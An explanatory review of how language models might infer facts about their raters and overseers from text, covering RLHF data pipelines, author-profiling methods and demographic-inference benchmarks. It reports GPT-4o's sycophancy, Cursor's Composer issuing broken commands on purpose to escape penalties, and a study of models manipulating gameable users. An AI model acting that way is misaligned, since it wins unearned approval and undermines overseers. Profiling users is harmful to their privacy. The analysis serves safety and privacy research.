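# What language models can infer about their raters and overseers from text alone

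## What do raters and overseers write that a model can read?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers build it in two broad stages. In pretraining, a learning procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions on an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. The resulting model can continue almost any passage, but it answers questions unreliably. Post-training turns it into an assistant, and for that the developers need somebody's opinion of which answers are good.

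The people or models that give those opinions are called raters. An overseer is anyone who supervises a model's behaviour, including raters, researchers, auditors and the people who write the model's instructions. Nearly all overseers write as part of their work, and their writing reveals something about them. Some of it reaches the model before it answers, some reaches it only through training, and much of it never reaches the model.

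### How a rating becomes a reward

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how a team turned GPT-3, a pretrained model from OpenAI, into an assistant called InstructGPT. Later projects have used variations of the method. First, paid contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, the texts that users send, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, the contractors ranked four to nine machine-written answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. Finally, the assistant answered new prompts, the reward model gave each answer a score, called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusted the assistant's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

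The reward model takes in a prompt x and an answer y and puts out a number r(x, y). If a contractor preferred answer y₁ to answer y₂, training lowers the quantity

−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance that the contractor prefers the leading answer. In the last step the team also subtracted a penalty as the assistant drifted from its imitation-trained starting point, so that it would not over-optimise against the reward model's mistakes.

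The raters' own writing matters because the x in that formula is the prompt, and the reward model scores each answer together with its prompt. If people who write in a certain way tend to approve a certain sort of answer, a reward model can learn that pattern from the training data without being told who the raters were.

### Prompts from the person who rates

For InstructGPT, OpenAI's customers wrote 26,584 of the 33,207 prompts in the reward model's training set and all 31,144 training prompts in the reinforcement-learning step, but about 40 contractors judged the answers. The contractors had to work out from the prompt what the customer wanted, often with little to go on. The median prompt in the reinforcement-learning step was 62 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the team had filtered out prompts with personally identifiable details. A model that guessed well about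 the customer would benefit only where the contractor had made the same guess.

It mattered somewhat which contractor judged. The contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some contractors' judgments and tested them on others', accuracy was 69.6%, about three points lower than the 72.4% for the contractors used in training. That difference is an average over a group the team had picked partly for agreeing with its own researchers, so it could hide larger differences on contested questions.

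In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), the person who wrote the human side of each conversation also judged the replies. This was a crowdworker, a freelancer whom the AI company Anthropic found through an online marketplace. The worker typed a message, read two replies, picked the better one and continued the conversation from there. In red-teaming sessions, which aimed to provoke bad behaviour, the worker picked the more harmful reply instead.

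Roughly 20 crowdworkers had supplied about 80% of the data when the team looked for its best contributors. If that share held for the finished collection of some 162,000 comparisons, each of the 20 made about 6,500 choices on average, over perhaps 1,600 conversations. The team chose its "select" workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their dialogues, without checking how well their choices agreed with anyone else's. Later it gave its crowdworkers retrained models roughly once a week for about five weeks. Many of the same people therefore wrote to successive models, and it is at least possible that a model could come to recognise a regular worker by style.

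Even in this arrangement, no individual's judgment went directly to the model. Everyone's choices trained a single reward model, which did the scoring. The person who wrote the prompt helped set the reward only through this shared model, though in a pool of 20 each person's choices have considerable influence.

Recent commercial practice mixes both arrangements. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the chat characters that people use on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Some annotators read other people's finished conversations and evaluate only the final reply, while others chat with the character themselves and judge after every turn. The reward model's input includes the whole conversation history, so it has access to anything the human participant has revealed over many turns when it scores the next reply.

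Two research datasets link writers to their ratings unusually explicitly. The first, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Participants wrote their own opening prompts, rated up to four replies on a sliding scale and continued the conversation with the model they rated highest. The researchers asked for some conversations about the participant's values and others about something controversial in the participant's community, which is a good way to get people to write revealingly. A pseudonymous ID links each rating to a profile that includes the participant's age, gender, education and religion. During the conversations, the models saw only the chat, not the profile, and were not learning from the ratings.

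Two years later, in *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the old ratings to train new models and brought back 530 of the original participants to try them. One model was trained on everyone's ratings together. Another also received a learned code for each person, which the researchers looked up by participant ID. Participants liked both better than an untailored model, but the individual code added very little to the pooled training. The researchers suggest this may be because people's preferences partly depend on what they ask about, so a model trained on the pooled ratings can learn to answer each kind of prompt the way the people who usually write it prefer. They did not isolate this effect, but it is the same mechanism that the x in the reward formula allows.

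Members of the public also rate models outside of studies. Arena's *How It Works* describes a website where a visitor types a prompt, compares answers from two anonymous models and votes. The models therefore read text written by the person who will judge their answers. Developers decide whether the votes are ever used as a reward. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the company uses software to remove personal and sensitive data from conversations in tests of unreleased models, then shares the conversation data with the models' developers to help them improve the models. Removing details such as names and addresses leaves the rest of the visitor's wording in place.

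### Thumbs and other reactions

Ordinary users also rate models, usually with one click. The click contains no text, but it is attached to a conversation that the same user wrote. As with Anthropic's crowdworkers, the model reads the user's messages before the user rates it. Ordinary users are a far larger and less selected group than those crowdworkers.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the best-known account of user clicks entering the reward. In an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, the company added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal. The updated model was sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts and impulses, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company's early assessment was that several simultaneous changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and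 that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. The episode shows that clicks from ordinary users have served as reward in a major product, but it is weaker evidence of what the clicks did on their own.

Other companies use clicks less directly in training. Nie and colleagues trained small models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation or send a thumbs-up, then used those predictions to select training examples. They found user signals noisy even after heavy filtering, and they describe using these signals in reinforcement learning as an open research question. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, when a user clicks either thumb, Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years and may train on it. Anthropic first detaches the user's ID, and it does not combine the feedback with the user's other conversations. This limits how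 much of one person's text stays together, but the stored conversation still contains everything the person typed in it.

Users can give feedback without clicking a rating button or intending to rate anything. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain how the software company Cursor turns the behaviour of people using its coding model, Composer, into reward, and can ship a new version as often as every five hours. Cursor tracks outcomes such as whether the model's edit stays in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up message, so the programmer who wrote the request also supplies the training signal.

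### Critiques and edits

A written critique usually reveals more about its author than a click does, but it usually arrives too late for the model to read. PRISM participants wrote comments averaging 29 words, but only after the conversation had ended. A team at Meta tried to predict whether a user would leave written feedback, and its classifier learned from whether a comment existed, not from its wording.

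A model can sometimes read feedback without the delay. A complaint in the middle of a chat becomes part of the next prompt, so the model reads it before trying again. For some participants in *PRISM-X*, GPT-4o condensed their stated preferences, demographic details and past rated conversations into a short profile. A model received this profile in its instructions before answering the same participant. This is the most direct case recorded here of a model reading about a person's earlier judgements before that person judges it.

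Raters' prose can also enter training as an example to copy. Contractors wrote the example answers for InstructGPT. Bai and colleagues let some of their workers edit a reply, then treated the edited version as better than the original. These edits affected less than 10% of the data from the final phase. From such edits, the reward model learns to score a rater's own sentences higher.

### Instructions and published writing

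The system prompt, the standing instructions placed before every conversation, is the text from an overseer that a model is most certain to read. When GPT-4o became sycophantic, OpenAI first rewrote its system prompt, before beginning the full withdrawal. The people who write these instructions seldom grade individual answers. But the same company decides which reward signals to use and how much each one counts, so an overseer's general wishes can shape the reward even for replies that no overseer reads.

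A model can learn from published writing during pretraining, long before anyone rates its answers. GPT-3 trained on a broad sample of the internet, where AI researchers post papers, essays and arguments about how to test models. Bai and colleagues published their instructions to crowdworkers and a demographic table of 28 select workers, 23 of them aged between 25 and 44. They also released their helpfulness conversations with the workers' choices, and Arena releases prompts with the votes on them. Whether a later model trained on any of these files depends on what its developer collected and filtered. A model that did could have learned something about raters as a group, or about a researcher by name, even if the prompt contains no clues about them.

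### Rubrics, and graders that are models

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer. The grader uses it to score answers, and the model in training ordinarily receives only the score. Increasingly, the grader is also a model. In *Autorubric* (2026), experts had prepared an average of 7.44 yes-or-no criteria for each prompt, a Gemini model checked the answers against them, and its score was the reward. The reward therefore depended on the experts' judgement, although no expert looked at the answers. Grading cost about $12 for fifty training steps.

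In other projects, people are further removed from the grading. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) has one model propose the criteria and another decide whether answers meet them. *Rubricon* (2026) trained a model to answer health questions using machine-written rubrics, and used physicians' criteria only to test it. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trained the grader on the median scores of several stronger models. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) still uses people's choices between pairs of reports to train a rubric generator, but a model applies the rubrics.

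It is unclear how far the largest developers have replaced human preference data with AI feedback. The RLHF Book's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a chapter of an online textbook, calls the collection of human preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process and notes that many new projects use AI feedback instead. A lecture from the same source, *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*, reports that AI judgements perform comparably in academic work, but that the leading laboratories still treat human preferences as a competitive advantage. AI feedback costs less, and human judgements are not better in every respect. A textbook chapter published by Manning gives the rule of thumb that human judgements are noisy but have little bias.

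When a model does the grading, it would be more useful for the model being graded to guess what the grader or its rubric favours than to guess the age or temper of the person who typed the prompt. That person awards no points, so guessing their traits could help only indirectly, if the grader rewards answers that seem to suit the asker.

### Four claims to keep apart

It is a short step from "the model reads the rater's words" to "the model plays to the rater", and the step runs together four claims:

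1. A model can infer a trait of the writer when somebody asks it to.
2. It makes the inference unasked, in the course of ordinary work.
3. The inference changes its answer.
4. Training rewards the change.

A quiz on texts by known authors can show whether a model is able to infer a writer's traits, but other questions need different evidence. To find out whether the model makes these inferences unprompted, researchers have to look at what it computes or outputs when nobody has raised the subject. They can test whether it answers differently depending on the writer by asking the same question in different voices and comparing the answers. To find out how training affects those differences, they need to track them over a training run.

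The fourth can also hold without the first. Suppose raters who type in lower case with no punctuation tend to approve short answers. Training could teach a model to give short answers to such prompts even if it couldn't answer any questions about who types that way. This would mostly serve readers well, but fitting an answer to its reader becomes a problem when it wins approval that the answer doesn't deserve.

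A model can learn to exploit its training feedback without its developers intending it. At Cursor, Jackson and colleagues at first discarded examples in which Composer had issued an invalid command. Composer then learned to issue broken commands on purpose when it was likely to fail, because those attempts were not penalized. A model trained on human feedback could similarly exploit gameable raters, people it can lead to approve a bad answer. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced this behavior with simulated users, only 2% of whom were gameable, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

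## How does writing give away facts about its author?

A model can treat one rater differently from another only if something in their texts sets them apart. A cue is any feature of a text that makes some authors more likely than others. A mention of grandchildren nearly rules out a teenager, while frequent commas barely change the odds of any particular trait. Most cues are weak, so author profiling, the prediction of a writer's traits from their writing, works mainly by adding up many of them.

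### What people write about and how they write it

Content cues lie in what the author writes about. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an online comment, invented but modelled on real ones, whose writer always gets stuck at a nasty intersection "waiting for a hook turn". The comment names no place, but GPT-4 named Melbourne, a city particularly associated with hook turns, in which a driver turning right waits in the left-hand lane. Anyone who knew the traffic rule could have done the same. Broad knowledge helps a great deal with content cues. On real Reddit profiles, GPT-4 did better in cases where human labellers had often needed a search engine, for instance to place a local drink, than in cases where they had needed harder reasoning.

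Style cues come from how a text is written, whatever its subject. They include spelling, punctuation, sentence length and the use of function words (small grammatical words such as "the", "of", "with" and "not"). *Automatically Profiling the Author of an Anonymous Text* (Argamon, Koppel and colleagues, 2009) reported cues of both subject and style in the same blogs. Teenagers wrote about school and being bored, and they left the apostrophes out of "dont" and "im". Bloggers in their twenties mentioned apartments and offices, and older ones mentioned husbands, wives and children. In English essays by foreign students, native speakers of Russian and Czech, which have no definite article, tended to leave out "the". Speakers of Romance languages sometimes put an "o" where English has another vowel, as in "outhor" for "author".

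The line between content and style is unclear. Argamon and colleagues counted "lol" and "wanna" as content because they treated any frequent word that separated the groups as a content feature. They also warned that content cues can be artefacts of the situation in which people wrote. If a company gives all the medical questions to one team of contract raters, the subject of a prompt reveals the rater's assignment and perhaps nothing else about them.

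### Adding up weak cues

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to combine cues. For two groups of writers, A and B, and a cue c, it reads

P(A | c) / P(B | c) = P(A) / P(B) × P(c | A) / P(c | B).

The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, the odds before anyone reads the text. The second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often writers in group A produce the cue than writers in group B do. Multiplying them gives the odds after reading.

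Suppose an author is equally likely to belong to group A or group B, and the text contains ten independent cues, each 1.3 times as likely to appear in writing from group A. Any one cue would raise the probability of A only from 50% to 57%. All ten together multiply the odds by 1.3¹⁰, or about 13.8, which raises the probability to 93%.

The prior odds matter as much as the cues. If only one writer in a hundred belonged to group A, the same ten cues would leave the probability at 12%. Population statistics can supply the prior odds. Gizmodo describes a case from Mislav Balunović, who worked on *Beyond Memorization*, where a writer mentioned living near a certain restaurant in New York City. The model worked out where the restaurant was and inferred from the area's population that the writer was probably Black. A guess based on a neighbourhood's population will be wrong about many of the people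 who live there.

Real cues are seldom independent, and then the simple multiplication claims too much. For two cues, the correct combined ratio is

P(c₁ | A) / P(c₁ | B) × P(c₂ | A, c₁) / P(c₂ | B, c₁),

where the second fraction compares only writers who have already produced the first cue. A fifteen-year-old who writes "dont" will usually write "cant" as well, but so will the occasional forty-year-old who writes "dont". After "dont", then, "cant" is unsurprising from either of them, and its ratio falls towards 1. If the ten cues in the example were really five habits, each showing up twice, the odds would be 3.7 to 1, or 79%. If they were all one habit, the probability would stay at 57%.

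Treating each word as independent evidence can greatly exaggerate how much a text reveals about its author. *Automatically Categorizing Written Texts by Author Gender* (Koppel, Argamon and Shimoni, 2002) measured how often men and women used common words in British books and articles. In fiction, men used "the" 520 times per 10,000 words and women 418 times. If every word were an independent draw at those rates, a 34,000-word document with the men's average rate would favour a male author by more than 10¹⁷ to 1. But each author has a personal habit. The paper's standard errors imply that individual men typically differ from the male average by about 100 uses per 10,000 words, which is as wide as the gap between the sexes. Assuming a bell-shaped spread, the document is only about 1.8 times likelier to be a man's. The first few hundred uses of "the" already establish the author's habit, which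 is only weakly related to sex, so later uses add little evidence.

The same study compared methods of combining cues. Naive Bayes, which multiplies the ratios as though the cues were independent, identified the author's sex in 64% of fiction documents and 61% of non-fiction. The researchers' main method, which adjusts the weights of all the cues together, reached 75% and 80%, even when trained on both genres at once.

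Features of a text sometimes reveal more about its author together than separately. Women used "for" and "with" more than men did, but the sexes used most other prepositions about equally, so a high count of "for" is more informative when compared with the total number of prepositions. For non-fiction, predictions of the author's sex were 68.5% accurate from function words alone, 67.2% from grammatical patterns alone, and 82.6% from both.

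### Author profiling before language models

These early profilers all worked in much the same way. Researchers gathered texts by authors whose traits they knew, counted how often each feature appeared in each text, let an algorithm learn a weight for every feature, and tested the result on texts the algorithm had not seen.

Koppel and colleagues used 566 documents with equal numbers of male and female authors in each genre, so that guessing would give 50%. Function words alone predicted the author's gender with 73.7% accuracy, and adding grammatical patterns raised this to 77.3%. For fiction, sixteen function words gave 79.4%. Two limits matter for raters. The documents averaged about 34,000 words, whereas a typical InstructGPT prompt ran to a few dozen. Also, a profiler trained on fiction did barely better than chance on non-fiction, where men and women used "the" almost equally often.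 Style cues may be less tied to topic than content cues are, but they still depend on the kind of writing, so patterns from novels shouldn't be expected to hold for requests to a chatbot.

Argamon and colleagues worked with less formal writing. They inferred sex and age from the posts of 19,320 bloggers, averaging 7,250 words per blogger, and native language from 1,290 essays of roughly 600 to 850 words by students from five countries. The table shows the share of authors they classified correctly, beside the share they would have got right by guessing the same answer for everyone.

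| Trait | Constant guess | Style | Content | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 50.0% | 72.0% | 75.1% | 76.1% |
| Age (13–17, 23–27 or 33–47) | 42.7% | 66.9% | 75.5% | 77.7% |
| Native language (one of five) | 20.0% | 65.1% | 82.3% | 79.3% |

For sex and age, content and style together did only slightly better than content alone, so the two overlap a good deal. The age bands have gaps between them, which makes the task easier than guessing an arbitrary adult's age. The content figure for native language is less reliable because the students wrote on assigned topics, and the instructions may have differed between countries. The style result for native language is more reliable, and adding spelling mistakes and other oddities raised it above 80%.

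Performance dropped when the texts were shorter and messier. PAN, a series of public competitions in text analysis, gives every team the same data and ranks their programs. *Author Profiling 2013* (PAN, 2013) documents its first profiling contest, which used social media posts and the same three age bands. The best program on English text got both sex and age right for 38.9% of authors, against a baseline of 16.5%. No team passed 60% on sex alone. Each file held at most 1,000 words, and the organisers had deliberately kept authors who had written very little. Later contests varied the task. In 2017, teams had to identify Twitter users' sex and language variety, according to *Overview of the 5th Author Profiling Task at PAN 2017* (Rangel Pardo, Rosso and colleagues, 2017).

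Accuracy was much higher with enough writers and enough words from each. Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2013), in *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media*, analysed the Facebook updates of about 75,000 volunteers, who had each written at least 1,000 words and averaged about 4,100. Earlier psychologists had mostly counted words in hand-made categories, such as "family" or "anger". Schwartz and colleagues instead drew their words and phrases from the updates themselves, an approach they call open-vocabulary. They fitted their predictor on three quarters of the volunteers and tested it on the rest. It identified sex correctly for 91.9% of them, compared with 78.4% using the hand-made categories and about 62% for always guessing "female". For age, the correlation between prediction and truth was 0.84, which in this fairly young sample means a typical error of about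 five years. Personality was much harder to predict.

Two findings of the Facebook study bear on language models. First, the number of detectable cues grew with the sample size. When the team looked for words and phrases that differed reliably between the sexes, it found 7 among 500 people, 1,489 among 5,000 and 13,152 among 50,000. Ordinary writing contains a great many faint cues, and it takes a very large body of text to find them. Second, much of the work of profiling can happen before anyone supplies labels. A program grouped words into topics based only on which words occur in the same messages, with no information about who wrote them. A predictor that used only these topics still got sex right 87.5% of the time.

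### Why next-word prediction rewards guessing the author

Older author-profiling systems needed a collection of texts labelled for each trait they predicted. Language models acquire a similar ability in pretraining, without being trained specifically to predict authors' traits.

At each step of pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss, the quantity that training lowers, is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the token that actually came. Suppose again that writers belong to group A or group B, and that the text so far is t. The best possible forecast for the next word w is

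P(w | t) = P(A | t) · P(w | A, t) + P(B | t) · P(w | B, t).

P(A | t) and P(B | t) are the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives from the cues in t. A perfect forecast therefore includes an inference about the author.

Schwartz and colleagues found "my wife" strongly typical of men, so suppose that after "dinner with my", men write "wife" 20% of the time and women 2%. A forecaster with no idea of the writer's sex should give "wife" a probability of 11%. One who has seen ten cues like those in the earlier example, and is 93% sure that the writer is a man, should give it 18.8%. If the next word is "wife", the loss falls from 3.18 bits to 2.41. Sometimes the cues mislead and the loss rises, but averaged over many texts, weighing them correctly never raises the loss, and lowers it wherever the groups would continue differently. Training pushes the model's weights towards whatever calculation achieves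 this lower average loss, using the rest of the text in place of the labels that older profilers relied on.

*Truesight*, an essay on the forum LessWrong whose title is also a nickname for the ability, makes this argument informally. The essay calls the writer's identity the strongest predictor of the next token. That is probably too strong, since grammar and subject matter determine most words regardless of the writer. The essay also makes a more careful argument about compression. A model's loss on a text, in bits, is the length to which the text could be compressed using the model, and the shortest description of a text probably includes some description of its author.

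This reasoning applies only to traits that affect a writer's later words. Pretraining gives a model no reason to infer a writer's blood type from a film review, for example. The reasoning also describes an ideal prediction, which a real model may approximate with shortcuts. A model could learn that "favourite" is more likely than "favorite" after "colour" without representing that the writer is British.

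Pretraining also teaches a model what it needs to state its guess. Web text includes many posts in which people mention their age or job, and pages that explain what a hook turn is and where drivers make them. Staab and colleagues therefore used off-the-shelf models with no extra training in profiling. They gave the models a person's comments and asked for guesses with reasons. On data from PAN's 2018 contest, GPT-4 beat every earlier system by a wide margin, including those built for the task.

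That doesn't establish how much of the ability is sensitivity to style. The *Truesight* essay acknowledges that most of the evidence for the more striking results is anecdotal, and it lists more ordinary explanations, such as a place name in the text or an author whose work the model has memorised. *SPARC* (Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues, 2026) controls for topic. It tests whether models can tell if two podcast transcripts of about 200 words come from the same speaker. When both passages came from one episode, so that the topic no longer separated the speakers, four older text-comparison networks had error rates of 45% to 49%, where 50% is guessing. GPT-5-mini and Llama-3.3-70B had error rates of 34.5% and 32.2%. These two models were therefore using something besides the topic, but it may not have been style alone, because a host and a guest play different parts in a conversation. Under the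 same conditions, they did only a little better than guessing at whether two speakers were of the same sex, with error rates of 44% and 42%.

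## How accurately do models infer age, sex, education and other demographic facts?

Published accuracies for inferring an author's demographics range from 98% to well below what a model would score by always giving the same answer. Newer models do somewhat better than older ones, but much of the variation comes from how much text the model was given and who decided the correct answers.

### Facts that a human reader could find

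Research on this question in language models began with *Beyond Memorization*, the source of the hook-turn example. Staab and colleagues took 520 public Reddit profiles, with about eleven comments each, from forums where people were likely to reveal personal details. They looked for eight facts: age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and place of birth.

Nobody had recorded the true answers, so the researchers inferred what they could about each person from their comments. They rated each label from 1 to 5 for certainty and for difficulty. They could see the names of the forums, which the models could not, and could use a search engine for the hardest cases. The labeling took about 112 hours. They kept the 1,066 labels they were at least "quite certain" of, then gave nine models the same comments and asked for three ranked guesses at each fact.

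GPT-4 did best. Its first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time, and one of its three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. The second figure slightly overstates its accuracy, because three guesses at someone's sex will almost always include the right one. The researchers estimated that GPT-4 needed 1/100 of the money and 1/240 of the time that human labellers would. Those savings matter to anyone who wants to profile thousands of strangers, but they hardly matter when a model is reading a rater's prompt anyway.

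| Fact | Profiles with a confident label (of 520) | GPT-4's first guess agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 41 | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 165 | 91.5% |
| Location | 232 | 86.2% |
| Age | 120 | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 74 | 71.6% |
| Education | 115 | 67.8% |
| Income | 40 | 62.5% |

The labels cover about a quarter of the 4,160 possible answers to eight questions about 520 people. The researchers were confident of a person's age in fewer than one profile in four. GPT-4's 85.5% accuracy was therefore measured only on facts that a careful human had already found in the text, which is a much easier test than inferring facts about a Reddit user picked at random. If GPT-4 had guessed at random for the 241 people without a confident label for sex, its accuracy on sex across all 520 would have been about 76%.

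The score also measures agreement with a human labeller, who may be wrong. If the labeller and GPT-4 both assume that a keen amateur mechanic is a man, but she is a woman, GPT-4's guess still counts as correct.

Overlap with training data is a smaller worry. The comments are old enough to be in the models' training data, but when Staab and colleagues checked for memorised passages, they found only a few common web addresses and quotations. Rote recall is therefore unlikely to explain the models' accuracy, though training could still have given a model some vaguer information about people who posted often.

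### Baselines, Brier scores and calibration

In 2024, researchers compared GPT-3.5's guesses about people with what those people had reported about themselves. They gave the model essays from 2012 profiles on the dating site OkCupid, about 300 words per person, and asked one plain question at a time, such as whether the author was male or female. They recorded the model's top choice and the probability it gave each possible answer.

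| Trait | Baseline accuracy | GPT-3.5 accuracy | Baseline Brier score | GPT-3.5 Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 50% | 86% | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Education (college or not) | 56% | 79% | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Ethnicity | 60% | 82% | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Age (up to 30, or over) | 53% | 66% | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Sexuality | 93% | 67% | 0.29 | 0.42 |

The baseline is the accuracy someone could achieve by guessing from knowledge of the population, without reading the text. GPT-3.5 was right about age for 66% of profiles, 13 points above the baseline for age, and about sexuality for 67%, 26 points below the baseline for sexuality. Answering "straight" every time would have been more accurate than the model. The other groups were too small to account for all of its errors on sexuality, so at least a quarter of all profiles must have belonged to straight people whom GPT-3.5 misclassified.

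Accuracy counts only the top choice, so it treats a hesitant guess and a certain one alike. The Brier score takes the probabilities into account. For one person it is

B = Σₖ (pₖ − oₖ)²,

where pₖ is the probability the model gave to answer k, and oₖ is 1 for the true answer and 0 for the others. Averaged over everyone, 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. With two answers, a forecast of 50% each always scores 0.50. A forecast of 90% scores 0.02 when it is right and 1.62 when it is wrong.

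This explains the odd row for age, where GPT-3.5 beat the baseline on accuracy but did worse on the Brier score. A model that assigns 90% probability to every guess and is right 66% of the time averages 0.66 × 0.02 + 0.34 × 1.62, or about 0.56. That is worse than the 0.5 it would get by always assigning 50% to each of the two options. If it had assigned 66% to the same guesses, it would have scored 0.45.

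A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. Outsiders with enough known answers can correct a badly calibrated forecaster by checking how often it was right when it said it was 90% sure, then replacing the 90% with that figure. When the researchers corrected GPT-3.5's probabilities this way, its Brier score improved from 0.53 to 0.31 for age and from 0.42 to 0.18 for sexuality, while accuracy barely changed. The original probabilities therefore contained useful information about both traits but were heavily overconfident. A model guessing about a rater in mid-conversation ordinarily lacks the known answers needed for this correction, so it has only its uncorrected probabilities.

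Accuracy for sex fell only from 90% to 88% when the researchers dropped profiles containing words that indicated the author's sex, so those words did not explain the result. Accuracy was 80% on student essays too recent to be in GPT-3.5's training data. The lower figure need not mean that the model had memorised dating profiles, because the students had also written on set topics. Dating profiles are written to describe their authors, and most other texts of 300 words reveal less about the people who wrote them.

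### Invented authors and better profilers

Staab and colleagues kept their Reddit data private to protect the people in it, so nobody else could rerun the test. Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024) built a public substitute, SynthPAI, which they describe in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*. GPT-4 invented 300 people, each with the same eight kinds of personal fact and a matching writing style. Models played these people in 103 simulated Reddit threads, with instructions to hint at their profiles without stating them outright. The researchers checked by hand what each of the 7,823 comments revealed. Volunteers shown a mixture of these and real Reddit comments told them apart 51.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

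GPT-4 again scored highest of the 18 models, at 76%. Scores were about ten points lower than on real Reddit profiles, but the models ranked in the same order. Yukhymenko and colleagues think the original test was easier because real people sometimes announced their age or town, which the invented people were not supposed to do.

Because SynthPAI has true answers, it also gives a rough check on human labelling. Human labels matched the underlying profile 83% of the time, while labellers in the original Reddit study agreed with one another about 90% of the time. The comparison suggests that two readers can agree and both be wrong fairly often, though invented comments may mislead people differently from real ones.

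SynthPAI has its own bias, which probably inflates the models' scores. The researchers kept only the labels that matched the true profile, which removes many of the people whose writing is atypical of their profile. The text also reflects GPT-4's predictions of how a person with a given profile would write. A model can therefore do well by associating the same kind of writing with fifty-year-old teachers as GPT-4 does, whether or not real ones write that way.

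Later work has mostly tried to improve accuracy by organising the task. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides it among four copies of a model in a system called AutoProfiler. One plans, one fetches posts in batches of ten, one extracts personal details, and one reconciles them with the profile so far. With GPT-5 on SynthPAI, a single direct request got age right 71.9% of the time and AutoProfiler 84.8%. For occupation the figures were 78.2% and 97.5%, and for sex 93.2% and 95.7%. Switching from GPT-4 to GPT-5 while keeping the direct request helped much less, raising accuracy on age, for example, by only 2.5 points.

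It is unclear how much AutoProfiler's extra components improve accuracy. In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) ran both methods with GPT-4o on a filtered part of SynthPAI, and AutoProfiler scored 88.3% against 88.7% for the direct request. Their scoring accepted an age range that contained the true age, or a correct country where the model had missed the town. This scoring is probably part of the reason a direct request to GPT-4o scored higher than Du's team got from a direct request to GPT-5. SynthPAI has also been public since 2024, so newer models may have trained on it.

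Khan and colleagues' own system, GraphProfiler, scored slightly lower, at 86.7%, but it shows which posts led to each guess. It turns a person's posts into a network of facts linked to their sources, then queries the network about one trait at a time. The researchers also tested it on 208 real Reddit users who had displayed their age or sex in a tag beside their name and had written about 450 comments each. After direct statements of age or sex were filtered out, GraphProfiler scored 80.8% for age and 88.5% for sex. On the 143 users whom all the methods could process, the plain direct request scored highest, at 94.8% for the two traits together.

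This is good evidence that GPT-4o can infer age and sex from hundreds of comments, and the users supplied the labels themselves. It is weaker evidence about people in general, because people who display their age beside their name may also give more hints about it.

Du and colleagues also chose very active Reddit users, who averaged 857 posts and comments, and had no record of their true attributes. Two of the researchers judged a sample of 1,000 inferences and approved every one that AutoProfiler had rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for confidence. Checking an inference against the posts it was based on is a more lenient test than having judges make their own inferences without seeing AutoProfiler's and then comparing the two.

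Models infer occupation less accurately when the categories are narrower. Davoudi, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics*, gave models 50 tweets from each of 383 verified Twitter users. Gemini 1.5 Pro classified 78% of the users correctly with 18 broad occupational groups, but only 62% with 38 narrower ones. GPT-4o scored 68% and 56%. BART, a much smaller language model from 2019, scored 70% and 51% when given a few examples, so inferring broad occupation does not seem to require a frontier model. The labels again came from the researchers, who had read the users' profile descriptions as well as their tweets. Verified users with large followings also tend to tweet about their work.

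Within a family of models, larger models are generally more accurate. On the original Reddit test, the smallest version of Llama 2 scored 51% and the largest scored 66%. Size is a poor guide to accuracy across families. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports that a Gemma model with 12 billion weights outperformed a Qwen model with 14 billion.

### What people type to chatbots

Raters mostly write requests to a machine, whereas Reddit comments address other people and are often about the writer's own life. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, used text closer to what raters write. They collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan whose age, gender and country they knew. Llama-3.3-70B removed messages that openly stated such facts, then guessed the facts from the remaining messages.

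The results for each group work out to about 76% accuracy for gender, where always answering "male" would give 66%. For age, in four bands, the model was right about 52% of the time against a baseline of 40%, and a conventional classifier using simple features of the text did nearly as well. Country was much easier to infer, at 81% against 43%, partly because the language a person uses with ChatGPT helps indicate where they are.

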